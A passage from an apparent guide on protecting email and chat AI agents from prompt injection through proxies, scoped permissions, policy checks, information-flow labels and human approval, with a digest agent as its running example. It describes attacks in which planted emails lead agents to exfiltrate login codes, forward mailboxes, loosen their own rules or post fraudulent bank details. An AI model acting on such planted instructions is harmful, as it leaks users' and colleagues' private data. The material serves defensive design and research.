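| Tools | Everything the mail, file and chat connectors offer | "Search mail" and "post message" | Proxy |
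| Operations on mail | Read, change, delete and send | Read | Service scope |
| Files | Read every file the employee can open | None | Service scope |
| Messages | The whole mailbox | Unread inbox messages since the last digest | Proxy |
| Recipient | Any person or channel | One team channel | Proxy, or partly a Slack bot account that belongs to one channel |
| Text of the post | Anything | Plain text of limited length, with no web addresses | Proxy |
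| Time | Any hour | 7.30 to 7.45 on working days | Proxy |
| Number of calls | Unlimited | One search and one post a day | Proxy |

The mail and file services can enforce only two of these limits through scopes. Most of the others need a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the services and checks every tool call. The proxy holds the real credentials and gives the agent a token that works only with the proxy. It forwards calls that are within the limits and returns an error for the rest. Zhu and colleagues keep the credentials away from the agent because an agent that held them could submit a harmless plan for checking and then do something else.

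The proxy can also reduce what the model sees. It could leave out automated messages that contain login codes, as well as all attachments, since a team digest needs neither. Simple pattern matching would miss some codes, but an attacker couldn't get the ones it removed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the employee has 40,000 messages in her mailbox, can open 12,000 files and can post in 150 channels. With the broad grant, a hijacked agent can reach all of these and email any address. With the narrow grant, it can reach perhaps 60 unread messages (0.15% of her mailbox), no files and one channel, and it has access for only 75 minutes a week, less than 1% of the time.

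The remaining 60 messages are her newest, and may include the ones an attacker most wants. The agent would handle 15,000 messages over 250 working days, so an attacker who could hijack it every morning would eventually see a large share of her mail. The limits also don't prevent the agent from writing a false or indiscreet digest.

A proxy's token for the mail service still covers the whole mailbox, so anyone who breaks into the proxy gets access to all of it. The proxy also can't limit what the agent does through any other connection it has to the same services.

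Developers may need to add these checks themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each call is allowed. In such a framework, the digest agent could still post anywhere the employee can, even if "post message" were its only tool.

### Who writes the rules?

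Somebody has to turn limits like these into rules that software can apply, and most employees can't write code. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, nearly all of them research proposals. It distinguishes how a user states a rule, how the system derives an internal rule from that statement, and how the system enforces the internal rule.

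In the simplest case, the employee writes the formal rule herself, such as one that lets "post message" run only with one channel's ID. A menu with choices such as "always" and "never" is easier to use, and ordinary code can turn her choice into a rule. In other systems, she writes "only post to my team" and a model translates this into a formal rule. Some systems don't ask her for a rule, and a model predicts one from her request or past decisions. Using a model saves her effort, but the rule is then more likely to differ from what she wanted.

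Code can enforce a rule deterministically even if a model wrote the rule. But if the model wrote the wrong channel into the rule, the code would allow posts to that channel every morning.

Of the 21 systems Michael and Roesner examined, twelve are designed to reduce the user's effort, eleven state their rules in some formal way, and twelve enforce their rules deterministically. None fully achieves all three. The deterministic group is broader than its name suggests, since it includes three systems that ask the user to decide whether an action complies.

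Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. This is a serious gap for an agent that runs every day, because the employee may change teams or the channel may gain new members. Another six do not specify what kind of attack they are meant to stop, so their results are hard to judge.

### Rules about individual calls

Progent, a system built by Shi and colleagues, checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments. One rule for the digest agent would allow "post message" if the channel matches the team's ID and the text contains no web address. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an error explaining why and can continue with its task. In the example of Alice's to-do list, the agent fails to forward the inbox but still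 posts the summary.

A model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside, and can propose changes as the agent gathers more information. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a hostile email could then cause the model to loosen the rules.

Progent's current design limits this risk with a deterministic check on every policy change. A change is a narrowing if the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed. Any other change is an expansion. To tell them apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If such a call exists, the change needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect automatically. For instance, restricting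 posts to a single channel is a narrowing, while adding permission to send mail is an expansion, regardless of any reason given in the email.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. These tests used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to hijack. But the rules also helped Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, whose rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

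In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the protection came from blocking calls outside the rules the model had written. The first set of rules alone brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. The rate fell to 0% when a reviewer examined those rules and every expansion. The researchers assumed this reviewer was security-conscious and would reject a malicious address, so real employees may do worse. They would have few decisions to make, because only 6% of changes were expansions.

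A simpler defence asks a model which tools a task needs and removes the rest, without looking at the arguments passed to them. It let more attacks through than Progent and also caused the agent to fail more legitimate tasks. If a task needs a tool for one purpose, this defence can only allow every use of the tool or none. More detailed rules can therefore be less disruptive than crude ones.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that makes the agent favour a particular supplier. It also doesn't check the text an agent shows its user. If a company adds Progent as a separate proxy, its rules don't apply to built-in agent tools that bypass the proxy. Since the rules test only a call's arguments, the digest agent would need extra code to limit the time and number of its calls.

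*Beyond OAuth* takes the idea further with PAuth, a system that works out the specific operations a request implies and authorises only those. In the paper's tests, which included AgentDojo, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that a manipulated prompt might include requests the user did not intend, and that requests can be ambiguous. "Post anything the team should know", for example, would be hard to translate into exact operations.

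An administrator can write the digest agent's rules by hand, without any of this machinery, because there are few of them and the task does not change. Hand-written rules often contain mistakes, so it is worth testing them on a week of old mail, including some emails that ask the agent to do something forbidden.

### The smallest set of scopes

A proxy works best if the credentials behind it are also narrow, because a fault in the proxy then exposes less. MiniScope calculates which scopes an agent should request for a given plan.

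Cutting an agent's permissions to what its task needs is difficult because a service often accepts any one of several scopes for the same method. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 methods. Choosing the narrowest scope for each method separately can still give the agent more access than necessary. Suppose a task needs methods A and B. One scope covers A and two other methods, a second covers B and another two, and a third covers A, B and two others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each method gives the agent the first two scopes and access to six methods, while the third scope alone would allow only four.

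MiniScope chooses the agent's permission scopes by solving an integer programme, a type of optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers. Each scope has a variable that is 1 if the agent gets the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The solver adds up the number of methods each chosen scope allows and makes this total as small as possible, provided that every method in the plan has at least one chosen scope that allows it. If the user has already granted some scopes, the solver keeps them and covers the rest of the plan with the scopes that increase the total least.

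The calculation adds 1–6% to the time an agent takes. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes, the commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and the open-weight models 20–34%. Using a model also cost about six cents more per request for tasks across several services. Ordinary code is therefore better suited to choosing scopes.

The researchers then used the solver to check the 2025 versions of the connectors for ChatGPT and Claude. Six of the nine requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting mail, although the connector was advertised only for reading it. The companies may have changed these connectors since, but an administrator can still compare a connector's list of tools with its consent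 request.

When a plan requires a new permission scope, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow it once, for the session or always. If the user has granted only read access and a planted email tells the agent to delete a message, the user will see an unexpected request for more access. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Both the users and their requests were artificial, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often real users would be interrupted.

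Counting the methods a scope allows is a crude way to measure risk. A scope that only allows sending mail scores lower than one that allows five harmless ways to read calendar settings. Zhu and colleagues note that developers can substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope does not discuss whether there is only one best set of scopes. Two sets might have the same score even if only one allows deletion, so someone should look at the result before approving it.

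MiniScope also can't make scopes narrower than those the service offers. For the digest agent, it would choose permission to read mail and post messages, which an administrator could work out without it. MiniScope is more useful for a general assistant with dozens of tools.

### Predicting what a user would allow

Software can also learn from the user's decisions, so that she makes a few and it handles the rest. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. In scenarios about work, health, finance and other subjects, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, either once or always. Some requests were for data the task did not need.

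The researchers used the "always" and "never" answers to build a predictor. It combines a language model, which is given a person's earlier choices, with a recommendation method used by shopping sites, which draws on the choices of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Limiting it to high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of requests, and the user had to decide the rest.

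These figures are less impressive when compared with a program that approves everything, which would be right about 69% of the time because that share of the answers in the data were "always". With no history for a user, the predictor was right only 66.9% of the time, but it was still better than approving everything because it refused many of the requests that users would have refused. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% once a user had answered between one and four scenarios.

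Even with a full history, the predictor wrongly approved 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused. Its accuracy was 79.3% for Slack and 76.4% for cloud drives, compared with 92.0% for calendars. These error rates may be acceptable for suggesting an answer to the user, but they are too high for software that releases confidential files without asking.

More basically, people's choices are a poor guide to what a task needs. When participants mistook unnecessary data for necessary data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Nine in ten shared unnecessary data in at least 15% of cases. A predictor that copied these choices perfectly would also share too much. Wu and colleagues present their predictor as an early exploration and suggest that users should still decide uncertain cases. In a company, the data often belongs to customers or colleagues too, so one employee's preferences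 should not decide who gets it.

### Why a "never" rule can miss a tool

An employee might prefer a standing rule about consequences, such as "never delete anything", that applies to every service she connects. To enforce it, the software has to identify which tools delete things. This isn't always clear from their names, and one tool may do different things depending on its arguments.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether a language model could make this connection. The model read each tool's name, description and list of arguments, then labelled what the tool could do. A proxy stored the labels and used them to apply the user's rules. For the test, three people independently labelled 120 tools, among which Yan had deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes cases.

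Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model's reported confidence was low reduced the share of missed tools to 11%, but led to unnecessary prompts or blocks for 7% of the tools the rules did not cover. Reported confidence was usually high even when the model was wrong, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

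The labels also varied between runs. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels at least once, while ten clear tools got the same labels every time. If a company reinstalled the same connector, a rule could therefore stop covering one of the connector's tools.

The 14% is a share of tools in a deliberately difficult set, so it doesn't mean that 14% of deletions would get past the rule. A company with ordinary, clearly described tools would probably see fewer misses. But once the proxy has stored a wrong label, the rule fails every time the agent uses that tool. Yan also tested only honest descriptions, and someone who wrote a malicious tool could describe it as harmless. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

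On the full set of 120 tools, the model's labels exactly matched the human ones for 72.5% of tools, compared with 43.3% for a keyword search and 16.7% for broad categories modelled on OAuth scopes. The best alternative is to have a person check the labels, as Yan did for a separate study of how people use such rules. This is practical for a company that approves a few dozen tools, provided someone repeats the check when a vendor adds or changes a tool. The digest agent doesn't need a "never delete" rule because neither of its two permitted tools can delete anything.

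### Temporary permissions and drift

In July 2026, Microsoft recommended building an agent's permissions around small tasks, such as "create a draft ticket", instead of around a team or department. Each agent should have its own identity, a named owner and a list of approved tools. Reading and writing should be separate roles, and deleting or exporting data should need extra approval. Microsoft also advised companies to limit each role by location, type of data and operation.

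For permissions an agent needs only occasionally, it recommends temporary elevation, in which the agent keeps a minimal role and gains an extra permission only while a job requires it. The extra permission may come from a temporary role, a short-lived token or approval for a single action, and it should expire automatically.

Suppose the digest has to include sales figures from one spreadsheet on the last working day of each month. A permanent permission to read files would expose thousands of documents for a job that runs twelve times a year. The program could instead give the agent access to that spreadsheet for ten minutes each time. It should do this on a fixed schedule, before the agent reads any mail, because a stranger's email may have prompted any file request the agent makes after reading the inbox.

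Ending the permission does not remove what the agent has already read. The sales figures remain in the model's context, and a planted instruction could still cause the agent to use them. The program should therefore start each morning with a new context. It could also handle the spreadsheet in a separate run that has no access to the mail.

The main objection to narrow permissions is that they stop agents from doing useful work. An agent that can't open an attachment may leave out the most important message of the day. Its users then ask for more access, and a busy administrator may grant far more than they need. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad reading role because its first job only involves reading. When the job expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, the team adds a wider permission than it intended without redesigning the role. Microsoft calls this growth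 "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited". It also warns that temporary access with no expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising every call correctly and keeping an agent's permissions minimal over time. An agent may hold a permission for months after it last needed it without ever making an unauthorised call, so checking each call does not catch the unneeded permission.

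There is little evidence of how often narrow permissions disrupt real work. *Authorization Architectures* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate these systems and argues that they should report wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Progent's results suggest that detailed rules need not disrupt work much, but they come from short, well-defined tasks. Microsoft's advice includes no measurements.

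The objection is weak for the digest agent. Its needs rarely change, and if a limit is too tight, the employee will notice a gap in the digest and can open the message herself. The objection is stronger for a general assistant, whose next task may need a tool that nobody anticipated. For such an assistant, setting permissions for each task and requiring approval for any expansion makes more sense than one fixed role. But this approach interrupts people more often, and it protects the company only if they refuse inappropriate requests.

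To limit drift, companies can give every added permission an expiry date and remove those the agent has not used for a month or two. If the team also wants the digest agent to create support tickets, a second agent with its own role may be safer than a wider role for the first. Companies can also review refused calls. A correctly configured digest agent should almost never attempt a forbidden action, so each refusal points to a faulty rule, overreach or an attack. If the agent needs the same temporary permission every morning, that permission belongs in its regular role, where someone reviewing the agent's access will see it.

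## Which permissions should not be combined in one agent?

An agent with few permissions can still be dangerous if it reads text from outsiders, handles private data and can post messages. The morning digest agent does all three in one run with only two narrow permissions. An agent without private data would have nothing to leak, and outsiders would have no way to instruct an agent that never read their text.

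### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes such an agent fetch the private data and send it out. A mail connector alone provides the first two, because a mailbox holds private data and anyone can send email to it. An image or a clickable link can provide the third.

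He is mainly warning people who combine tools themselves. When researchers reported such attacks on finished products, the vendors usually closed the outbound channel. But if an employee connects one company's mail tool and another company's web browser to the same agent, neither company controls the combination.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes files because a stranger's email told it to does harm even though nothing leaves the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third property. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

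- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties in the same session, without starting a fresh context, should run only with supervision, such as a person's approval.

Both rules are based on the assumption that filters will sometimes fail. Willison (2025) describes a test of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) in *New prompt injection papers*. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of those defences. Removing one of the three properties works even if the model obeys every planted instruction.

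The digest agent breaks Meta's rule because posting a message changes what is in the channel. It would also have the full trifecta if the channel had guests from other companies or automatic link previews. The employee could remove any one of the properties, but each removal would have a drawback.

| Property removed | How | What the digest loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Read only mail from colleagues | News from customers and suppliers | A colleague forwards a stranger's message, or the agent posts something private by mistake |
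| Private data | Read only a shared address whose mail the whole team may see | The employee's own mail | A stranger's false claim appears in the channel |
| Changing state or communicating | Show the digest only to the employee, without images or links | Automatic posting | The digest misleads her |

Meta interprets the last option loosely. In its example, an assistant called Email-Bot may still send mail to trusted recipients, or to anyone once a person has checked the draft. By that standard, a digest agent that can post only plain text to one fixed channel probably complies. This is the easiest choice for the digest, although the team will still read whatever the agent writes.

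An agent can also change its properties during a session if the change is one-way. Suppose the employee's private digest should mention train strikes. The agent could look them up on the web first, then lose web access before opening the mailbox. If it opened the mailbox first and then used the web, a planted email could make it put private data into a web request.

#### Harm with only two properties

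Meta's diagram originally marked every pair of properties as safe. Willison objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can cause harm even without access to private data. For example, a digest agent that reads only mail sent to a public enquiries address could still post a fraudster's bank details as a supplier's new ones. Meta accepted the objection and changed the diagram.

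The other pairs are also unsafe. A planted email can falsify a summary even if only the employee sees it. The finance agent that posted Shane Mac's bank balances did so without any attacker, because it had access to private data and a way to post. Meta says its rule does not cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in an answer, and that it is a supplement to least privilege.

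A more practical objection is that many useful office agents need all three properties. Meta concedes that its rule is hard to apply to background processes, where asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective. One example is a digest that runs at half past seven, before the employee is awake. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep all three properties in a product without giving them all to the same model.

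### One model plans and another reads

In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. A planning model sees only trusted instructions and chooses the tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

In the digest agent, the planning model would call "search mail", and the program would store the messages in a variable, a named container whose contents the planner can't read. The planner would then call the quarantined model to summarise the messages, and the summary would go into a second variable. The planner would call "post message" with the second variable's name as the text, and ordinary code would replace the name with the summary just before posting.

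A planted instruction can still affect the quarantined model, but that model can only write text, and the planner, which can act, never reads the instruction. The product has all three of Meta's properties, but each model has at most two.

#### CaMeL: the plan as a program

In CaMeL (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop this pattern. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

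The planning model writes a complete Python program from the user's request and the tool descriptions. A special interpreter runs the program and records the sources of each value. Before a tool call, the interpreter can check this record against a policy. For instance, it can block an email whose text comes from a private file if the recipient isn't allowed to read that file.

Outside text can influence which steps of the agent's plan run, but it can't add new ones. If the plan contains "if the customer wants a refund, post to the finance channel", a stranger can trigger that post by asking for a refund. The stranger can't make the agent forward the mailbox unless the plan already includes that step.

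A practical drawback of this design is that the planner has to write code to handle results it has never seen. Developers therefore have to document the exact format of each tool's output, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). Christodorescu and colleagues add that the approach assumes tools with clear meanings, such as "send mail". An agent that works by clicking and typing on a screen doesn't have such tools.

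Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of the AgentDojo benchmark in which several agents share the work. With CaMeL on each agent, the average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. They switched off the policies on data, so this protection came only from keeping untrusted text away from the planners.

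GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that this does not mean the model is immune, because the attacks do not adapt to it.

CaMeL also made the agents less useful. Without it, the five models completed an average of 71.7% of the ordinary tasks in this version of AgentDojo. With it, they completed substantially fewer, though the drop was smaller for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL cut the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models and 13.4 points for those two.

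*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a harsher trade-off on newly generated test cases. CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but its agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks. With another defence, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of the tasks. These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single successful attack.

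### FIDES: labels that follow the data

The planner in FIDES, a system from Microsoft, chooses one step at a time, so it doesn't need a complete plan in advance. Ordinary code checks each step using labels on the data. Computer scientists have studied this technique, called information-flow control, since the 1970s.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be just "public" or "secret", but a list of the people who may read the data is more useful.

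When the agent derives new data z from x and y, the labels combine as follows:

- z is trusted only if both x and y are trusted.
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), which means that only people who may read both x and y may read z.

For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The model's context also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it. A tool call the model writes inherits this label, because any part of the context may have influenced the call.

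FIDES can apply two checks before a tool call runs. The trusted-action check allows the call only if the decision to make it, and any important argument such as the recipient, came from trusted data. The permitted-flow check allows the call only if every recipient is permitted to read the data. The second check alone doesn't stop a prompt injection, but it limits where the data can go.

Putting an untrusted email directly into the planner's context would make the whole context untrusted, and the agent could do very little afterwards. FIDES therefore stores such data in variables, as in the two-model pattern. Its planner can open a variable, which CaMeL's planner cannot do, but the planner's context then takes on that variable's label.

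#### Two emails in the morning digest

Suppose two emails arrive overnight. In one, a customer moves a delivery to Monday. In the other, a stranger tells the agent to find the latest login code and email it to an outside address. Suppose also that someone has given the agent a "send mail" tool it doesn't need, which makes the attack possible.

1. The planner starts with the employee's instructions, which are trusted, and calls "search mail". FIDES labels both emails untrusted and puts their text into separate variables. The planner sees only the variables' names, so its context stays trusted.
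2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise each variable separately. From the customer's email, the model writes "Delivery moves to Monday". It may try to obey the stranger's email, but it can't search for the code or send mail, so it only produces more text. FIDES labels both summaries untrusted.
3. The planner calls "post message" with the team channel's name and the two summaries. The decision to post and the channel's name both came from the employee's instructions, so the call passes the trusted-action check. The policy allows the text itself to be untrusted.

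The team learns about the delivery, and the stranger can at most get an odd or false line into the digest. FIDES didn't need to identify the hostile email, because it treated both emails the same way.

If the planner instead opens the variables and reads the emails itself, its context becomes untrusted, and the stranger's email may cause it to call "send mail". FIDES blocks that call, but it also blocks the legitimate post to the team. It would block the post even if the customer's email were the only one that morning, because the label records where text came from, not what instructions it contains.

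If a company also required the permitted-flow check, the digest would be almost empty because the rest of the team did not receive the customer's email. The strict audience check on the channel would have the same effect. Microsoft's researchers let a tool send data if it passes either check. Under that rule, the employee's standing instruction to post the digest counts as her decision to share it.

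Summarizing each email in a separate request also matters. If the quarantined model received all the mail in one request, the stranger's email could make it copy a login code from another message into the digest, and the trusted-action check would still allow the post.

#### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table compares it with an undefended agent and with a simpler agent that checks labels but doesn't hide untrusted text in variables. The percentages are for tasks without an attack.

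| | Undefended agent | Labels and checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

With the checks switched off, FIDES let 21 attacks through because nothing stopped its planner from opening an untrusted variable and acting on it. The checks provided the guarantee, and the variables recovered some of the tasks that the checks would have blocked. FIDES recovered more tasks with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

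The zero in the table means that no attack broke the policies, but it is less impressive than it looks. The researchers labelled a type of data untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a real company doesn't know in advance where an attack will appear. They also didn't count attacks that altered text, such as by making a summary false, but didn't change the agent's actions or breach confidentiality.

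### When the instructions really are in the email

These designs work best when the user's request determines the steps, as in "Summarise my mail and post it". They work less well for "do what Alice asks in her email", because the choice of tools depends on the email's contents.

Sometimes the planner needs only a small piece of information, such as when an employee asks the agent to add any meeting request to her calendar. The planner can use the quarantined model to check whether an email contains such a request and restrict its output to "yes" or "no". That single bit is too little to carry an instruction. If the output is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A stranger could still create an unwanted meeting, but he couldn't turn the calendar entry into an outgoing email.

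A to-do list is harder to handle because it can call for almost any action. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as depending on retrieved data in this way, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES is designed to block these tasks and usually does.

#### Asking a person less often

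Instead of refusing such a task, the agent can ask a person. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier comparisons were unfair to systems like FIDES because they compared a protected agent that had to finish every task alone with an undefended agent that could do anything. In practice, products often make undefended agents ask for approval before consequential actions, so a fair comparison should count those requests.

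One proposed measure is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. A second is the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each. When k is zero, this is the share it completes without needing any approvals.

The agent PRUDENTIA uses FIDES's checks but gives its planner the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid steps that would need approval. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and which tools it will use next. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which relabels that data as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

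The table gives the results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo. The ordinary agent asks before every consequential action.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without approval | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA needed about one approval for every eleven completed tasks, while FIDES needed about one for every two. This improvement depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks on its own. PRUDENTIA also cost more to run, at about 3.9 cents per office task with GPT-4o compared with 1.7 cents for FIDES.

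Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve every legitimate request and stop every hostile one. Endorsement makes that assumption riskier. If the email with ten jobs also contains a hidden instruction, one careless click marks that instruction as trusted, while separate approvals would give the user another chance to notice the unwanted action. The researchers suggest showing the labels and the data's origin in the request, but leave the screen's design to future work.

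Fewer interruptions are still a benefit, because people who see many approval requests may stop reading them. But the checks only replace approvals that exist for security. An agent that misunderstands the employee's instruction can take a harmful action even when all the data it uses is trusted.

### Where the separation breaks down

If a planted email falsifies a summary, the summary stays false under all of these designs. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. FIDES could block any post containing text derived from untrusted data, but then the digest could not report a customer's email at all. The program can still use the untrusted label to mark the line in the digest as coming from outside.

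The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If a company treats all mail from colleagues as trusted, a stranger's message would be labelled trusted once a colleague forwards it. Lists of permitted readers can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues listed an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent never showed the database text to its planner, but it included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details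 to an outside address.

Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately. The receiving agent's planner gets only the instructions, and the data arrives in variables with its labels intact. This reduced the remaining attack success rate from 0.2% to zero, and lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points. It would also help when one agent reads another's posts in a chat channel, but only if the chat service transmitted the labels with the text.

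FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the pattern of an agent's actions, either. If the digest agent alerted a public channel whenever a private email mentioned redundancies, sending the alert would reveal that such an email existed, whatever text the alert contained.

### What products have adopted

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the feature as experimental, and developers have to switch it on. Once enabled, it hides untrusted results from the main model by default and processes them with a quarantined model. It can also turn a blocked call into an approval request that shows the tool and the label that caused the block.

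By default, the framework treats a tool's output as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label it, which is risky. In the digest agent, forgetting to label the output of "search mail" would make a stranger's email as trusted as the employee's own instructions, and the checks would allow actions they are meant to block. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer for mail, though it would block more legitimate work at first.

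Finished products seem to rely on other methods. Michael and Roesner examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, including Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. The agents mostly asked the user to decide or used a model reviewer, a second model that judges whether an action may go ahead. The researchers could not see the products' internal code, so they may have missed some separation. A company that needs separation should ask the vendor which model reads outside text and which tools that model can call.

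The digest agent's steps are the same every morning, so a developer can write them in ordinary code without a planning model, and the company doesn't have to wait for vendors or use an experimental framework. The program searches the mail, gives each message to a model that has no tools, removes web addresses from the resulting summaries, and posts the summaries to the fixed channel. No model chooses tool calls, so an email can't trigger one. A general assistant can't work this way, because its steps change with each request.

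## When do products and rules require a person to approve?

When a developer can't fix an agent's steps in advance, a company can involve people at several points before, during and after a run.

### Before, during and after a run

| Form of oversight | When | What the person does | Example with the digest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | Before | Chooses allow, ask or never for a class of actions | Always allow posts to the team channel, never allow sending mail |
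| Plan review | Before | Approves the intended steps | Agree to "search mail, summarise, post" |
| Approval request | During | Allows or denies one action | Read the digest and channel name before it goes out |
| Draft-then-send | During | Sends the finished item herself | Find the digest waiting as a draft |
| Stop control | During | Ends the run | Halt the agent when it starts opening old mail |
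| Log review | After | Reads a record of the agent's actions | Look through refused calls once a week |
| Undo | After | Reverses an action | Delete a bad post |

A person who sets a standing rule can decide thousands of actions at once without seeing any of them. Plan review gives the person some detail before they approve. In the older version of Anthropic's Chrome side panel, Claude lists the websites it will use and describes its approach, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it and asks again only before sensitive steps, such as downloading a file. The newer panel has no plan to approve, and in its manual mode Claude asks before each action.

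Having an agent write drafts for a person to send has an advantage over having it request approval, because the agent doesn't need permission to send. Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite scope, for example, lets a program write drafts but not send them, so a draft stays unsent even if the approval software fails. The scope also lets the program change and delete mail, and a company would need a proxy to block that.

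Oversight after the agent finishes cannot prevent the first mistake, though an employee can sometimes undo the damage, for example by restoring a deleted file.

### How software can enforce an approval

Suppose the digest agent writes "sales-team-clients" instead of "sales-team" in its "post message" call, and a proxy checks every call. An enforced approval would then have six steps:

1. **Proposed call.** The model returns the call with a channel and the text of the digest. Nothing has reached the chat service yet.
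2. **Policy check.** The proxy compares the call with the standing rules. Posts to the usual channel run at once, but the rule for channels with outside members is "ask".
3. **Pause.** The proxy stores the call and shows the employee an approval request. Ordinary code builds the request from the stored arguments, because the agent's own description of the call could be wrong.
4. **Decision.** She allows or denies the call. The proxy saves her decision with her name, an expiry time and a hash of the arguments, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. If she doesn't answer in time, the proxy refuses the call.
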